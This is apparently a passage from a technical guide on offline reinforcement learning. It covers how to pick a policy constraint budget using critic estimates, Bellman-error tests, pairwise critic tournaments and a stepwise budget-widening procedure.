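Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared several offline rankings, including fitted Q-evaluation and the average squared distance from the recorded actions. No ranking was best in every case, and with few trials a random choice was often competitive. Distance from the data did reasonably well on the energy and industrial tasks, but it can't be used to choose a penalty strength because the heaviest penalty normally gives the smallest distance and so would rank first. It is more useful for rejecting a run that has drifted unexpectedly far from the data.

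### The critic's own values

The first critic can rate a bad policy highest, so the second critic is still needed to choose between policies. In the three-action example, relying on the first critic alone would pick the greedy policy, which earns nothing.

Wu and colleagues found that the critic's average estimate was a poor predictor of performance across settings and training runs, even in runs where the estimates stayed within a reasonable range.

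*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) uses a more cautious rule. It compares the critic's value for the starting states with the returns in the dataset, and takes each run's result from the training step where the two are closest. This rejects greatly inflated estimates, but it also counts against a policy that really is better than the behaviour policy, because the recorded returns come from the behaviour policy. In the three-action example, the rule would select the policy that copies the data, because that policy's estimated value of 1.32 is closest to the recorded average of 1.28.

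Critic values worked better in a study of bus control. Buses on a busy route tend to bunch, and operators can prevent this by holding some of them at stops. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained holding policies on 50 simulated morning peaks on a route in Chengdu. The data contained no deliberate holds, so the researchers treated unusually long travel times between stops as holds.

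They trained policies with many different settings, recorded each critic's average value at the end of training, and ran each policy through 100 simulated peaks. The policies formed two clear groups, those that had learned almost nothing and those that worked, and the critic values separated the two. The rank correlation between critic value and return was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

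The ranking was less precise among the working policies. Under the best policy, the simulated intervals between buses had a standard deviation of 96 seconds, and the average hold was 28 seconds. For the five policies with the highest critic values, the standard deviation ranged from 98 to 125 seconds and the average hold from 15 to 44 seconds. Shen and colleagues propose using the critic only to shortlist these five, then running them all on the real route and keeping the best.

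This result may not carry over to choosing α. The training objective had no penalty for leaving the data, so the study compared other settings, not penalty strengths. It also covered only one simulated route. All the critics underestimated the returns, which the researchers attribute to data that mostly cover low-reward situations. Overestimation is more common in offline learning, and it can give a failed policy the highest estimated value. Critic values may help identify failed runs on similar problems, but the study gives little reason to trust them for choosing between two budgets that both seem to work.

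### Testing the Bellman equation

A user can screen critics by checking whether they satisfy the Bellman equation on held-out data, as the correct Q-function does. The simplest test averages the squared *temporal-difference error*, the difference between Q(s,a) and its one-step target, but this average can be lower for a wrong critic than for the correct one.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a good state, where the episode ends with a reward of 1, or a bad state, where it ends with a reward of −1. The correct values are 0 for the action and 1 and −1 for the two states. At γ = 0.99, the targets for the action are 0.99 and −0.99, so its squared error is 0.98. The final steps have no error, so the average over both steps is 0.49. A critic that still values the action at 0 but values the two states at 0.5 and −0.5 has a lower average squared error, 0.25.

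The squared error includes random variation in the next state as well as the critic's real mistakes, and a critic can lower this error by understating the differences between states. Separating the variation from the mistakes usually takes an additional regression for each critic, and that regression also has to be tuned.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, avoid the extra regression by comparing critics in pairs. Let δ_i be the temporal-difference error of critic Q_i before squaring. Each critic receives the score

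$$\max_j\left\{\left|\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(Q_i-Q_j\big)(s_t,a_t)\;\delta_i(t)\right| - \text{penalty}_{ij}\right\}$$

and the lowest score wins. If Q_j is correct, Q_i − Q_j is exactly the error in Q_i, so the product reveals whether that error also violates the Bellman equation. Random variation in the next state cancels in the average because nothing is squared. The penalty allows for the possibility that none of the candidates is correct.

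In the example above, the correct critic scores 0 before the penalty. The wrong critic is off by 0.5 on every final step, and its temporal-difference error there is also 0.5, with the same sign. The product of the two errors is 0.25 on these steps, which are half the rows, so the wrong critic scores 0.125 and the tournament picks the correct one.

The basic version's guarantees require a condition on how the Bellman backup behaves under the data distribution, since the backup can enlarge errors when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. An importance-weighted version removes this condition, but it must estimate how often the evaluated policy would visit each recorded state and action. It also assumes that the data cover everything the policy would visit, which may not hold for a policy trained with a loose constraint.

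In experiments on Hopper and the DeepOPE benchmark, the basic version was competitive with an earlier tournament method and often more accurate on Hopper. However, the tournament chooses the best value estimate for one given policy, not the best policy. To choose a KL budget, a user would have to train a policy for each budget, fit several critics to each policy, run a tournament for each, and compare the winning estimates. Errors in those estimates could still lead the user to choose a policy that strays too far from the data.

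### Widening the budget in steps

No offline test can reliably find the best budget, so it is sensible to start close to the data and loosen the constraint gradually. No experiment has tested the following procedure as a whole, but the evidence supports its parts.

1. **Normalise the values.** Scale the rewards or the critic's estimates so that learning rates and starting coefficients have similar effects across tasks. The differences between actions are a better guide to scale than the overall level of Q.
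2. **Measure the clone.** Train a policy by behaviour cloning and measure its divergence from the behaviour model. If a good copy already appears to be over budget, as it could with BEAR, either the estimate needs correcting or the budget has to be higher.
3. **Start with a small budget.** For a one-dimensional Gaussian policy, a KL budget of 0.1 allows the mean to move by about 0.45 standard deviations of the recorded actions. This may waste potential on mediocre data, where SelfBC's experiments found that a much lighter penalty often did better.
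4. **Watch the divergence and the value estimates.** Check individual states as well as the average divergence. If rewards never exceed 1 and γ is 0.99, any estimate above 100 is impossible. Estimates that keep climbing while the divergence stays constant suggest that errors are spreading through the critic's targets, and a coefficient stuck at its upper limit suggests that the budget is out of reach.
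5. **Widen the budget and compare.** Doubling it from 0.1 to 3.2 gives six settings. Train several runs at each and evaluate them with a second critic on held-out trajectories. Keep the smaller budget unless the improvement is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

If live trials are safe, the user can run the policy with the smallest budget first and add its experience to the dataset before increasing the budget. Comparing two policies may take many episodes. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, a difference of 5 in mean return reaches two standard errors only after 128 episodes with each policy.

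The new data can also change which budget is best. In the three-action example, once live trials have brought the critic's estimate of C's value to zero, the user can raise the budget to 1.24, and the policy will choose B every time and earn 2.
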